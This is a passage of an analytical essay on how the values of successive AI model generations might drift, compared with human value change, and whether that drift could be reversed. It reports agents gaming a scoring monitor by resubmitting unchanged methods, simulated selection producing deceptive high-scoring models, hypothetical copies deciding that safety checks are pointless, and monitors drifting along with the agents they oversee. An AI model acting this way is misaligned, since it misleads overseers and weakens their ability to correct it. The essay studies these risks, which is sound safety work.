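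### Drift while a system is in use

Values might also change after training ends. Suppose a company sets thousands of copies of a well-behaved model to work on a research project for several months. The copies read one another's notes and meet situations unlike anything in their training. One copy concludes in its notes that the company's safety checks are pointless. Others find this persuasive and repeat it. Tests before release could not have caught the change because it happened afterwards. If the copies also help to train the next model, a temporary change could become permanent.

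*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) offers indirect evidence on the first part of this scenario. The researchers used World Values Survey data to create 1,238 simulated people, each with a background and a set of values. Pairs of these simulated people had nearly 4,000 conversations in which they argued about subjects such as pensions and water limits for farmers. After each conversation, each participant stored a summary that could influence later ones. The researchers repeated this with three models, and another model judged which values each participant expressed.

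Few participants changed. By the stricter measure, 1.9 per cent drifted when GPT-4o played them, 3.9 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4 per cent with Gemma 4 E4B. But the final population was very different from the one the researchers had specified. People with traditional values who put security ahead of self-expression made up 10.3 per cent of the assigned population, but 18.4 per cent of the final one with GPT-4o, 37.2 per cent with Gemini and 39.2 per cent with Gemma. Moderates became rarer with all three models.

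Both results can be true because most of the departure from the assigned values came at the start, and Atif and colleagues measured drift from the first two conversations onwards. Fewer than half of the participants clearly expressed their assigned values even in those conversations. The model's own tendencies had already displaced them. When the researchers removed details such as age and religion and left only the assigned values, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 44 to 71 per cent, though they tried this on only 82 participants.

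These results are mildly reassuring about drift during use and rather worrying about handoffs from one model to the next. A model that can't faithfully play a moderate Peruvian farmer might also misrepresent human values when it writes training data for a successor, even if its own values never change. However, the participants had only about six conversations each. The drift measure also compared the first two conversations with a history that included them, which would hide some change. Nobody tried to persuade the models to abandon their own values, as opposed to values they were acting out.

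Over a longer period, which traits last would depend on what keeps restoring them. Planning well and acquiring resources are useful to almost any successor, so those traits will tend to return if one generation loses them. Care for people won't tend to return in this way unless someone rewards it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which alignment that people install while they control AI systems can erode once that control ends. It disappears in the long run if fully self-directed systems exist and alignment no longer helps systems to multiply. To preserve it, people would have to keep offering benefits that favour aligned systems.

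Testing each generation may not solve this, because tests are a form of selection too. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), most of the simulated strategies ended with deceptive models that scored well but had poor real values. Better evaluators worked only when the tests also changed over time. Both results depend on assumptions about how AI systems would reproduce and compete, so they show a possible danger but not how likely it is.

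### Whether models already behave better than people

The discussion so far treats distance from human values as a bad sign. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson (2025), a researcher at Forethought, points out that people fall well short of their own moral standards. He argues that AI systems at the time were nicer, more patient and more honest than most humans, and that future ones will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

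His explanation is about rewards. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still does, because people can frequently get away with them. Unlike evolution, developers can try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch an AI system constantly during training, though they will sometimes fail.

If Davidson is right, a model could be far from the average person on Zhang and colleagues' map and still be closer to what people admire. He also makes a version of the parity argument. AI systems might come to hold alien values as they learn more about the world, but humans who stayed in control might change theirs for the same reason, as they have before.

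Davidson calls the essay a rough research note and raises serious caveats. He expects future systems to learn mostly from automatically scored tasks, which could instil drives such as making constant progress and avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require. Those drives would be useful in a software engineer, but a future governed by them could be "mostly without any value". He suggests training such systems in simulated companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers and sometimes earn rewards for kindness.

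Davidson also thinks we know much less about what AI systems will value than about what humans value. Good values on average are less reassuring if the worst cases are much worse. A system that seizes power would also be atypical, since the seizure suggests that some of its training failed. He still leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, partly because the people most likely to seize power are unusually ruthless and may be cruel or vengeful.

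The weakest step is inferring good values from good behaviour. As Davidson says, training rewards AI systems for *appearing* nice and helpful. Even if current models do have excellent values, that doesn't show that later models will keep them.

### Values or learned answers

Nearly all this evidence comes from models' answers, and a model can learn the right answer about values the same way it learns the capital of France. People can also answer surveys insincerely, but researchers have reasons besides surveys to believe that people care about things. With AI systems, the answers are often the only evidence that they have values at all.

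Small changes in wording can have large effects on the values a model expresses. With a suitable prompt, Zhang and colleagues raised the importance that one Qwen model gave to power from 0.44 to 0.85 on a scale that ends at 1. Letting models reason before they answered also shifted their scores. Situational pressure had much less effect on answers expressing benevolence and universalism, so at least some of these answers seem to reflect something stable, which could be concern for others or an ingrained way of talking about it.

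What models say they value can also differ from what they do. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had six models repeatedly revise themselves, in nine runs each, and classified the values in the resulting instructions. All the models behaved safely, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't name safety as a value in any of its runs. A questionnaire about stated values would have missed this tendency. The owl experiment found a similar gap between what a model expressed and what it had inherited.

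One philosophical doubt is whether language models have any values of their own to measure. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines values broadly as systematic preferences and divides them by origin into inherent and acquired. Inherent values are internal checks that evolution has given living things to help keep them going, such as a taste for sweetness and a dislike of bitter berries that might be poisonous. Language models, according to the paper, have only acquired preferences, which they pick up from human text and feedback. Nothing is at stake for them, and they would do nothing to restore their power if it failed.

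Heylighen is reassured that AI systems lack a drive to survive and compete. He argues that without one they have no motive to dominate anyone, and that because they learn human values along with human knowledge, great intelligence won't come with arbitrary goals. But the comparison with human generations depends on what a system pursues, and acquired preferences can guide that as effectively as inherent ones.

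Heylighen's distinction also weakens the case for an AI anchor. He says inherent values persist because the body keeps enforcing them. A child whose parents teach it to despise food will still get hungry. If a new round of training removes an AI system's acquired concern for people, nothing comparable inside the system will bring it back.

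## Speed and the number of generations

Each round of training is another chance for an AI system to lose whatever concern for people its predecessor had, and companies train new systems far more often than people have children. AI values might therefore change faster than people can cope with, or pass through so many generations that little of the original values is left. Hanson doubts that speed matters at all.

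### Whose clock counts

Some people told Hanson that AI differs from other descendants because it might change faster. Hanson answered that value change through human culture should be pretty fast too. He also was not sure why he should care about clock time rather than the events the creatures involved live through.

Speed does harm only when one thing changes faster than something else that has to keep up with it. If everything in the world, including clocks and people, ran twice as fast, nobody would notice or be worse off. If AIs think a hundred times faster than people do, they can fit a thousand years' worth of argument and experience into a decade, and relative to that experience their values may change slowly.

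In his 2018 post on value drift, Hanson allowed that faster change could make drift worse for people whose discount rates are neither very low nor very high. A discount rate is how much less weight someone gives to an event for each year it is delayed. Suppose drift will destroy everything a person cares about, after 1,000 years in a human line or after 20 years in an AI line, and every year until then is equally good. Someone who discounts at 1 per cent a year loses 82 per cent of the future's total weighted value in the AI line, but only about 0.005 per cent in the human line. Someone who doesn't discount at all, and expects a billion more years, loses nearly everything in both cases. Someone who discounts at 20 per cent a year loses less than 3 per cent even in the AI line.

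Hanson added that altruists should discount according to how much has changed, not how many years have passed. He is right if they discount because plans go wrong as circumstances change. But if they discount because they give extra weight to people now alive, they have to go by years, since the number of years that pass determines who will still be alive.

If the values of an AI line changed as much in 20 years as human values have since Aristotle, someone who was 30 at the start would be 50 at the end, and would have spent those years dealing with systems whose aims kept changing. Human populations usually adapt to new values as older people die and children grow up finding those values normal, but a person who lives through the whole change can't adapt that way.

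Hanson makes a similar allowance when he writes about wages in his February 2026 post on Overcoming Bias. He predicts that wages would eventually return to subsistence level even without AI, once people found ways to increase the population faster. AI could make this happen sooner, so he thinks people today should want insurance against suddenly losing their jobs. Nobody today needs insurance against a fall in wages 500 years from now, so his advice makes sense only because people care when the change happens, as well as how much happens before it.

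Speed is not bad in itself. A slave in Aristotle's Athens would have wanted abolition to take ten years rather than two thousand. Fast change is also easier to notice. When values shift slowly, each generation grows up thinking the latest version is normal. If the values of a line of AI models changed quickly, people who had watched it from the beginning could compare its first values with its latest.

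### Checking at human speed

Noticing a change is only useful if people can respond in time. Courts, legislatures and elections work at a pace that suits human lives. If an institution takes four years to recognise a problem and act on it, few of the people it governs will have been replaced, but a company that released a new model every ten weeks would have released about 21.

Even specialists can fall behind the pace of AI development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The investigation took 11 weeks, between August and October, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). During those months Anthropic released several new models, including Claude Opus 5.5. It also finished training two others that it had not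 released when METR reported, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Human work can also slow AI development. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more of the company's code. The article calls this an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If people must do a tenth of a job at their old speed, the job can never go more than ten times faster, however fast machines do the rest. In an informal poll, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, while the company's models improved only about twice as fast as before. Human work that hasn't sped up could partly explain the gap, although informal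 polls may well exaggerate and the two figures measure different things.

So as long as people check every important step, an AI line can't get very far ahead of them. But a company in a hurry has a reason to check less, or to let AI systems do the checking, so the fastest lines will tend to be the ones that people examine least.

Anthropic already relies heavily on automated checks. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automated monitor screened every action before it went ahead and blocked roughly 21,000 in more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people.

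Such monitors partly address the worry about human time, because they work as fast as the agents they watch. Anthropic says they should also catch behaviour that develops gradually across many agents. But a monitor enforces its own standards, which may drift with the agents' standards if it comes from the same line. The two could then agree perfectly while both moved away from what people wanted. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, treat it as an open question whether human oversight can keep pace with automated research. They propose measuring this directly, because existing data come mainly from tests of what AI systems can do.

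Hanson's other answer was that human culture will change quickly too. He forecast a fiftyfold increase in the rate of cultural change, which would fit as much change as has happened in the 2,350 years or so since Aristotle's death into 47 years. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that human values drift mostly because new people replace old ones. If people still have children at about the same age, each generation would have to differ from its parents fifty times as much as past generations did, or adults would have to change their minds far more than surveys have found. Brain emulations could avoid this limit, because engineers could make new ones whenever they liked. Hanson's comparison is therefore more convincing for engineered humans, such as emulations, than for ordinary ones.

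### How long 94 generations take

About 94 human generations of 25 years have passed since Aristotle died in 322 BCE. A line of AI systems could go through that many generations in a small part of one human lifetime.

Anthropic's Opus models give a rough idea of the pace. The company released Opus 4 in May 2025 and followed it with Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, the last of which it announced on 22 September 2026 (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). That makes seven new models in 16 months, or about one every ten weeks. At this rate, 94 releases would take 94 × 16/7 ≈ 215 months, or just under 18 years.

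The time between releases varies. Anthropic published *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) on 5 August 2025 and *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) 111 days later, on 24 November. It announced Opus 5.5 only 60 days after *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026), which appeared on 24 July. At 60 days per release, 94 releases would take between 15 and 16 years.

Counting every model that Anthropic makes would give a much faster rate, but it would overstate the number of generations, because the models belong to several product lines that exist side by side. Opus 5 was the company's fourth model in two months, according to *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months* (Constantin, 2026), and at that rate 94 models would take less than four years. But when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it still recommended Opus 5.5 for everyday work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic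 just launched its most powerful Claude ahead of its IPO*. Models that a company develops in parallel are more like siblings, who belong to the same generation, than like parents and children.

Counting releases can also undercount generations, because a company may use models that it never sells. The unreleased models that METR learned about finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. If each had helped to shape the next, a generation would have lasted little more than a month. But Anthropic described Opus 4.1 as an upgrade to Opus 4, and an upgrade may change a system's values much less than training a new one from scratch. The figure of 18 years therefore shows that AI generations can be very short, but not that 94 of them would bring as much change as 94 human generations.

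### Why a release is not yet a handoff

People may still decide what a new model should value, even when an older one helps to build it. According to figures Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development but does none of the measured work fully autonomously (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*).

These terms come from a scale devised by Epoch AI, a non-profit research group. The scale starts at AL0, where AI plays no part. At AL3 an AI system collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it leads, and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, the top of the scale, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution without any human involvement. Mint reports that more than 90 per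 cent of the work had reached at least AL3 by August, and that less than 1 per cent had been at AL4 in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), describes how Anthropic arrived at these figures. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated how automated it was. Because Claude models judged how much of the work Claude models were doing, there is reason for some caution about the exact percentage.

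Even an exact percentage would not measure handoffs, since much of this research doesn't involve values. Claude could lead only a twentieth of the work and still strongly influence its successor's values if that twentieth included choosing the rewards. The figures on computing power are slightly more informative. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, but about 12 per cent of the part used for research that AI carried out. AI systems were therefore doing some of the work closest to their successors' values, though much safety research isn't about values and the week may not have been typical.

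The Indian Express reports that METR's findings also suggest people still control the process, and that most of the acceleration comes from researchers using AI models as assistants. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarises METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Lorica notes that other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

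People also test each model before release. Anthropic said that Opus 4.8 deceived people and cooperated with misuse substantially less often than Opus 4.7, and later that Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model on the company's main alignment test. These are the company's own measurements of behaviour, so they are limited evidence about values. But they suggest that successive models have moved closer to what their developer wanted, which would be surprising if nobody were guiding the changes.

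This could change soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet obstacles, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year. If he is right, strong handoffs could become routine long before Anthropic has released 94 Opus models. Handoffs could also happen more often than releases, since an AI system that trains a successor doesn't need to release it.

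### Drift with and without an anchor

A reader of Hanson's 2018 post on Overcoming Bias argued that great upheavals test any system of values, even one tied to a stable human nature. The reader expected this tie to be much weaker for AI systems, whose values can change with the next software update, and could not see what would make up for this. Hanson replied that he was questioning whether human and AI values differ so much in how easily they change. He had not said that value drift was unimportant.

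A simple model shows why this matters more than the number of generations. Let *x*(*t*) be the distance between generation *t*'s values and a common starting point, in one direction or the other. Each generation keeps a share *r* of its predecessor's departure and adds a random error of typical size *s*:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *r* × *x*(*t*) + random error of size *s*.

A lower *r* means the anchor pulls values back harder, and a lower *s* means they are copied more accurately. If we ran this history many times, the lines would end up in different places, and their spread would be the typical distance from the start. In each generation, the square of the spread is multiplied by *r*², and then *s*² is added. The spread stops changing when these effects balance, at *s*/√(1 − *r*²). Without an anchor, *r* is 1, so the spread keeps growing and is *s*√*n* after *n* generations.

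The numbers below are assumptions, not estimates.

| Line | *r* | *s* | Spread after 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, strong anchor | 0.9 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Human, weak anchor | 0.99 | 1 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| AI, no anchor, same errors | 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 |
| AI, no anchor, smaller errors | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

If AI systems copy values no better than people do and have no anchor, after 100 generations they are more than four times as far from their original values as a strongly anchored human line. If their copying errors are a fifth as large, they are still slightly closer than the human line after 100 generations, and pass its distance of 2.3 at about generation 132. Compared with a weakly anchored human line, the same AI line would stay closer for more than 1,200 generations. To compare human and AI drift, we therefore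 need to know the strength of the anchor and the copying fidelity as well as the number of generations.

The comparison is less favourable to AI when drift is measured over years instead of generations. At the Opus rate, 132 AI generations would take about 25 years, in which a human line goes through one generation and drifts by 1 unit. The AI line with smaller errors would drift that far in 25 generations, or less than five years. To drift no more than the human line over 25 years, its errors could be no larger than about 0.09. This supports both Hanson and his critics. The formula does not include clock time, so speed does not affect how far values drift over a given number of generations, but it determines how much of that drift people now alive will see.

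Nobody knows the values of *r* and *s*. The agreement between distant societies suggests that human values have some anchor, but *r* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.99 give spreads of 1.35 and 1.41 after two generations, so they would be hard to distinguish even with decades of surveys. In the experiments with chains of AI models, the models copied a trivial preference poorly, and restarting from a common original usually stopped traits from growing. Restarting acts as an anchor, so *r* doesn't have to be 1 for an AI line.

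The effect of an error on a whole generation also depends on how many minds share it. When millions of parents pass on their values imperfectly, many of their individual mistakes cancel out across the population, though the effects of influences they all share, such as schools and television, do not. One training run sets the values of every copy of a model, so every copy shares its errors. An AI company could therefore copy values more faithfully than any single parent and still shift the values of a generation of models further than human parents shift those of their children's generation.

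The model also assumes that errors are random. Suppose that each AI generation has random errors of 0.2 but also moves 0.05 units in the same direction, perhaps because users keep rewarding flattery. Without an anchor, this bias alone moves the line 5 units in 100 generations, compared with 2 for the random errors. With an anchor of *r* = 0.9, the drift from this bias would level off at 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. A slight bias that every generation shares could therefore matter more than large errors that vary, and testers who only compared each model with its predecessor could easily miss it.

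Competition between systems can produce such a bias without any developer intending it. Suppose a thousand AI lines drift independently, their distances follow a bell curve, and the line most willing to take resources from others takes over from the rest. The line that has gone furthest in that direction will typically be a little more than three times the usual distance from the start. After 100 generations with errors of 0.2, its values would be about 6.5 units away, although the typical line had drifted only 2. Competition between human societies can also push their values in one direction, but a winning AI system can run many more copies of itself as soon as it has the computers, while a human group has to wait for its children to grow up.

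## Whether the drift can be undone

Value drift in a line of AI systems does less damage if somebody can reverse it. Reversing it requires people who object to the change, have enough power to act, and have some way to recover the old values. One argument that AI drift is worse than human drift is that human drift has usually preserved these conditions, while AI drift might not.

### Who is left to object

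Slavery lasted for thousands of years, but each generation gave abolition another chance, because children in slave societies were born with much the same capacity for sympathy and argument as children anywhere else. Their parents could teach them that slavery was natural, but could not remove their ability to doubt it.

AI generations have no such supply of newcomers. If developers train each system to share its predecessor's outlook, the new systems may all be unable to see what has gone wrong. People who could see it might by then be dead or have too little power to act.

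The chance of recovery can matter more than the rate of drift. Suppose that in each generation a civilisation with good values has a chance *p* of losing them, and one with bad values has a chance *q* of recovering. In the long run it spends a share *p*/(*p* + *q*) of its time with bad values. If *p* and *q* are both 10 per cent, that share is a half. If an AI civilisation has only a 2 per cent chance per generation of losing its good values but can never recover them, it has an 87 per cent chance of losing them within 100 generations and is certain to lose them eventually.

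People could also keep the power to object but no longer want to. One writer imagines AI systems that always do what people want while also influencing what people want, and compares this to fixing a weather vane to a self-driving car and telling the car to go wherever the vane points. Each generation might approve of its own small step, even on reflection, and nobody alive at the end would want to go back, though their ancestors would have rejected where the steps led. A reader replied that a very intelligent AI system would foresee and prevent this, but it would have a reason to do so only if its developers had trained it to care about more than people's current wishes.

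### Why institutions might stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power without any AI system trying to take it. Governments, economies and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems need human work and thought to run. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Its need for educated workers and motivated soldiers has given it reasons to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order or join a revolt.

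AI could end this dependence. A government could live on taxes from AI companies' profits, use machines as police and soldiers, and predict protests. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from oil or similar sources and can ignore its citizens because it hardly needs their taxes. People would also lose influence over the economy if AI took their jobs. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the United States, but most of them get their money by working.

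Harmful ideas have also needed people to survive, so an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could keep an ideology alive and spread it, it could do far more harm to people without dying out.

This outcome could happen even if nobody wants it, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that does the same may fall behind its rivals. Some remedies could make things worse. For example, if a government supports unemployed citizens out of AI profits, they come to rely on the government for income just as it stops needing them.

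The argument doesn't depend on AI values drifting. Every system could carry out its instructions correctly while society moved away from what people want. But if AI values did drift later, people would no longer be able to correct them.

It is hard to know how much of institutions' good behaviour comes from their need for people, because every institution so far has needed them. Rentier states are only a partial test, since they still employ human soldiers and officials. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive at least some loss of dependence on people. Being needed can also harm people, as it did when slaveholders enslaved them for their labour. A master with no use for human labour would have less reason to enslave people or to keep them alive.

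### How values could become permanent

People who lose power sometimes win it back, but they might be unable to after lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of the world as locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. For values, this means that everyone powerful holds values from a much narrower range than before and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Change can still be possible after lock-in, since a ruler who could give up power but never will has also locked in the regime.

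In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill summarises their account of how this could happen. A dominant power writes a constitution, trains an AI system to understand and enforce it, and gives that system control of the police and army. It also stores copies of the original system in several places and, as the enforcing systems learn and change, reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what the American constitution means.

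Past rulers couldn't make their values permanent because they died, couldn't decide what the next generation would value, and couldn't found institutions that would reliably pursue their goals after their deaths. AI might remove all these obstacles. MacAskill points out that a future dictatorship might not need to watch its citizens, because it could design them to be loyal. New citizens would then no longer bring a capacity for dissent.

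A regime might become permanent gradually. In MacAskill's example, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity", a world government secures its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. The regime can last forever only if its risk of collapse falls quickly enough from one period to the next, and no government has yet shown that it can manage that. If every period carries a 10 per cent risk, the regime has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten of them, which would take 10,230 years, but it will certainly fall eventually. If it starts at 10 per cent and halves the risk each period, it has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever.

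None of this requires AI systems to hold the values in question. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Future humans with these technologies could make their own mistakes permanent. Reversibility therefore differs much more between past and future drift than between human and AI drift from now on.

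Human extinction would leave no humans to object. Barnett assumed that an asteroid would leave the universe empty. But MacAskill, in the Forethought essay, thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. AI systems that had replaced us would probably keep building their own civilisation, which could leave no room for another species to build one.

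### Human changes that nobody reversed

Human history also contains changes that people never undid. Garfinkel's example is the Neolithic Revolution, in which farming replaced foraging over much of the world. Slavery became common, diseases spread and social hierarchies grew stricter, and nobody chose any of this. Farming also fed far more people than foraging could, so most of the early farmers' descendants would have starved if they had tried to return to foraging.

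Garfinkel therefore questions what it means to say that humanity might lose control of its future, and suggests some clearer fears instead. If AI goes badly, even the most powerful people may have unusually little influence over their own lives. People may be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity may miss a rare chance to take control by coordinating well enough to make some good things permanent. He illustrates the first fear with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have no less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had, but they have much less control over their own lives.

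Garfinkel notes that missing the chance to control the future is a loss only if the people who took control would have chosen something better than what happens by default. Someone else in the discussion thought that the transition to AI might be humanity's first and last such chance. If so, it isn't reassuring that no earlier generation controlled the future, because those generations left later ones the chance to do so.

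Farming also left foragers' psychology largely in place. If Hanson is right that people in rich societies are partly returning to foragers' habits, some of what farming suppressed came back after thousands of years without anyone planning it. For a line of AI models to recover a lost value, there would probably need to be a record of the value and someone who wanted to restore it.

Human nature doesn't restore everything, however. Forethought's essay cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the faith had disappeared from Europe. Children were still born with a capacity for religious devotion, but they did not reinvent Catharism.

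### Storing, comparing and withholding models

AI values are in one way easier to restore than human ones. Nobody can question Aristotle about slavery today, but a company can keep an exact copy of a model, ask it and its successors the same questions years later, and go back to it if its answers were better. Comparing each new model with the stored original, and not just with its predecessor, would also reveal slow drift in a constant direction. Roe and colleagues found in experiments with chains of models that restarting from the original can also prevent some drift.

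Developers can also refuse to release a successor, which parents cannot do with a generation of children. If tests showed that a new model often went beyond what its users had authorised, its developer could cancel the release. But the developer could still use the model internally, where it could help to train the next one.

Going back also becomes harder with time. The older model will usually be less capable, so a company that restores it gives its competitors an advantage. If hospitals, power grids and armies come to rely on the newer model, people might no more be able to give it up than early farmers could give up their crops.

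A withdrawn model can also leave traces in later models. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile, even hostile, character that called itself Sydney. Users published their conversations with it, and developers trained later models on text that included them. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a few lines of prompting could make even Llama 3.1, from a different company, behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but deleting the original chatbot would not have prevented it.

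Stored models help only the people who control them. If people have lost power to AI systems, or to a dictator who uses AI, an archive of old models gives them little protection. The dictator could even use the archive to keep every later system loyal.

### Faults that nobody has looked for

Somebody has to notice a problem before anyone can restore an old model or repair a new one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI systems can repair ten problems that people already know about, including deception, flattery and power seeking. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, looked at the results and tried again. The agents were not allowed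 to use the test questions or to train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between a model's original score and a perfect score. A method that raised a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would close half the gap. They combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model's score on even one test.

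Anthropic, which ran the study with outside collaborators, reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced human researchers closed 20 per cent. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans had no chance to revise their ideas and each agent figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

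In another experiment, a weaker system corrected a stronger one. People would need this kind of correction over a long line of AI generations. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training examples for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found a set of some 2,400 examples that closed 65 per cent of the gap. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, closed 72 per cent.

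Known faults therefore look fairly repairable, at least in the short term. The study provides much less evidence about unknown ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't work on a fault that is too new or too rare to have a test. The gains on the unseen test are mildly encouraging because they show a repair can affect behaviour the agents weren't measuring, but that test still covered a fault people had already named. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the repairs would survive extended further training on other tasks.

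The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly cases in which an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a system that did try might cheat more without being caught.

Unnoticed mistakes could matter more than deliberate deception. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each AI generation does the research that shows its successor is safe. It assumes that no system is trying to deceive anyone, but training on human approval would still tend to remove the mistakes that reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss. The evidence of safety could also look stronger than it is. If five checks each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a fault, all five will miss it once in 100,000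 cases if they are independent, but perhaps once in ten if they share a blind spot.

Science usually corrects such mistakes in time. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until later experiments and theory forced them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that there may not be time for this in AI safety, because developers could release a system they wrongly believe is safe before anyone finds the error. The risk grows with each generation of systems. If each system has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly approved, there is about a 61 per cent chance of at least one wrong approval in 94 generations, though later tests might still catch it.

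Something like this has already happened on a small scale. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The company could respond because it still controlled the models.

### Ending drift without freezing mistakes

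Copying values perfectly would prevent drift, but it would also preserve whatever values people copied first. If the Athenians of Aristotle's time had done this, their descendants might still keep slaves. MacAskill's ghosts have the same problem. Madison owned slaves and helped write a constitution that protected slavery, so a court that always deferred to him would have been a poor guide on abolition.

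Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, thinks moral progress may work similarly, and that people who can design their successors could end it by making them agree with current opinion. He says they would be tempted to do this because leaving values open risks an eventual fascist takeover, which can make refusing to lock in one's own values look reckless.

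One compromise is to preserve a procedure for revising values instead of a list of conclusions. This leaves more room for correction, but people could still choose a bad procedure and be unable to replace it. It seems safer for now to preserve the means to reverse changes, such as stored models, independent institutions and people with enough power to use them. Christiano preferred to keep control for a similar reason, since people who have it can still give it away later.

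Competition partly determines whether anyone gets to make this choice. Values affect who succeeds, since people who love work may gain more resources than people who love leisure. One online essay considers whether this will still be true of advanced AI systems. A patient system that loved leisure could work as hard as its rivals and take its leisure later, so perhaps any values could compete equally well. This plan works only if the system's successors still love leisure, and ensuring this takes effort. A system that was happy for almost any successor to prosper could skip this effort and expand faster. The essay compares such systems to countries whose colonies broke away but still spread the parent country's influence across the world.

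The essay describes three ways this could turn out.

| Case | What happens to values | Whether anyone could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| One system takes over and keeps its goal | Drift stops, and one goal governs the future | Only if the goal allows it |
| Many systems copy their values perfectly | Drift stops, and the original mix of values lasts | Only if the systems with power want to |
| Many systems copy imperfectly and compete | Drift continues, partly under selection | Perhaps, but nobody could make the repair last |

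If one system takes over, or many systems copy their values perfectly, nearly everything depends on the values in place when that happens. People would need to find serious faults before then, and the evidence on undetected faults gives reason to doubt that they would. If competition continues, as Hanson expects, any fault could eventually disappear, but systems could also lose whatever concern they have for people.

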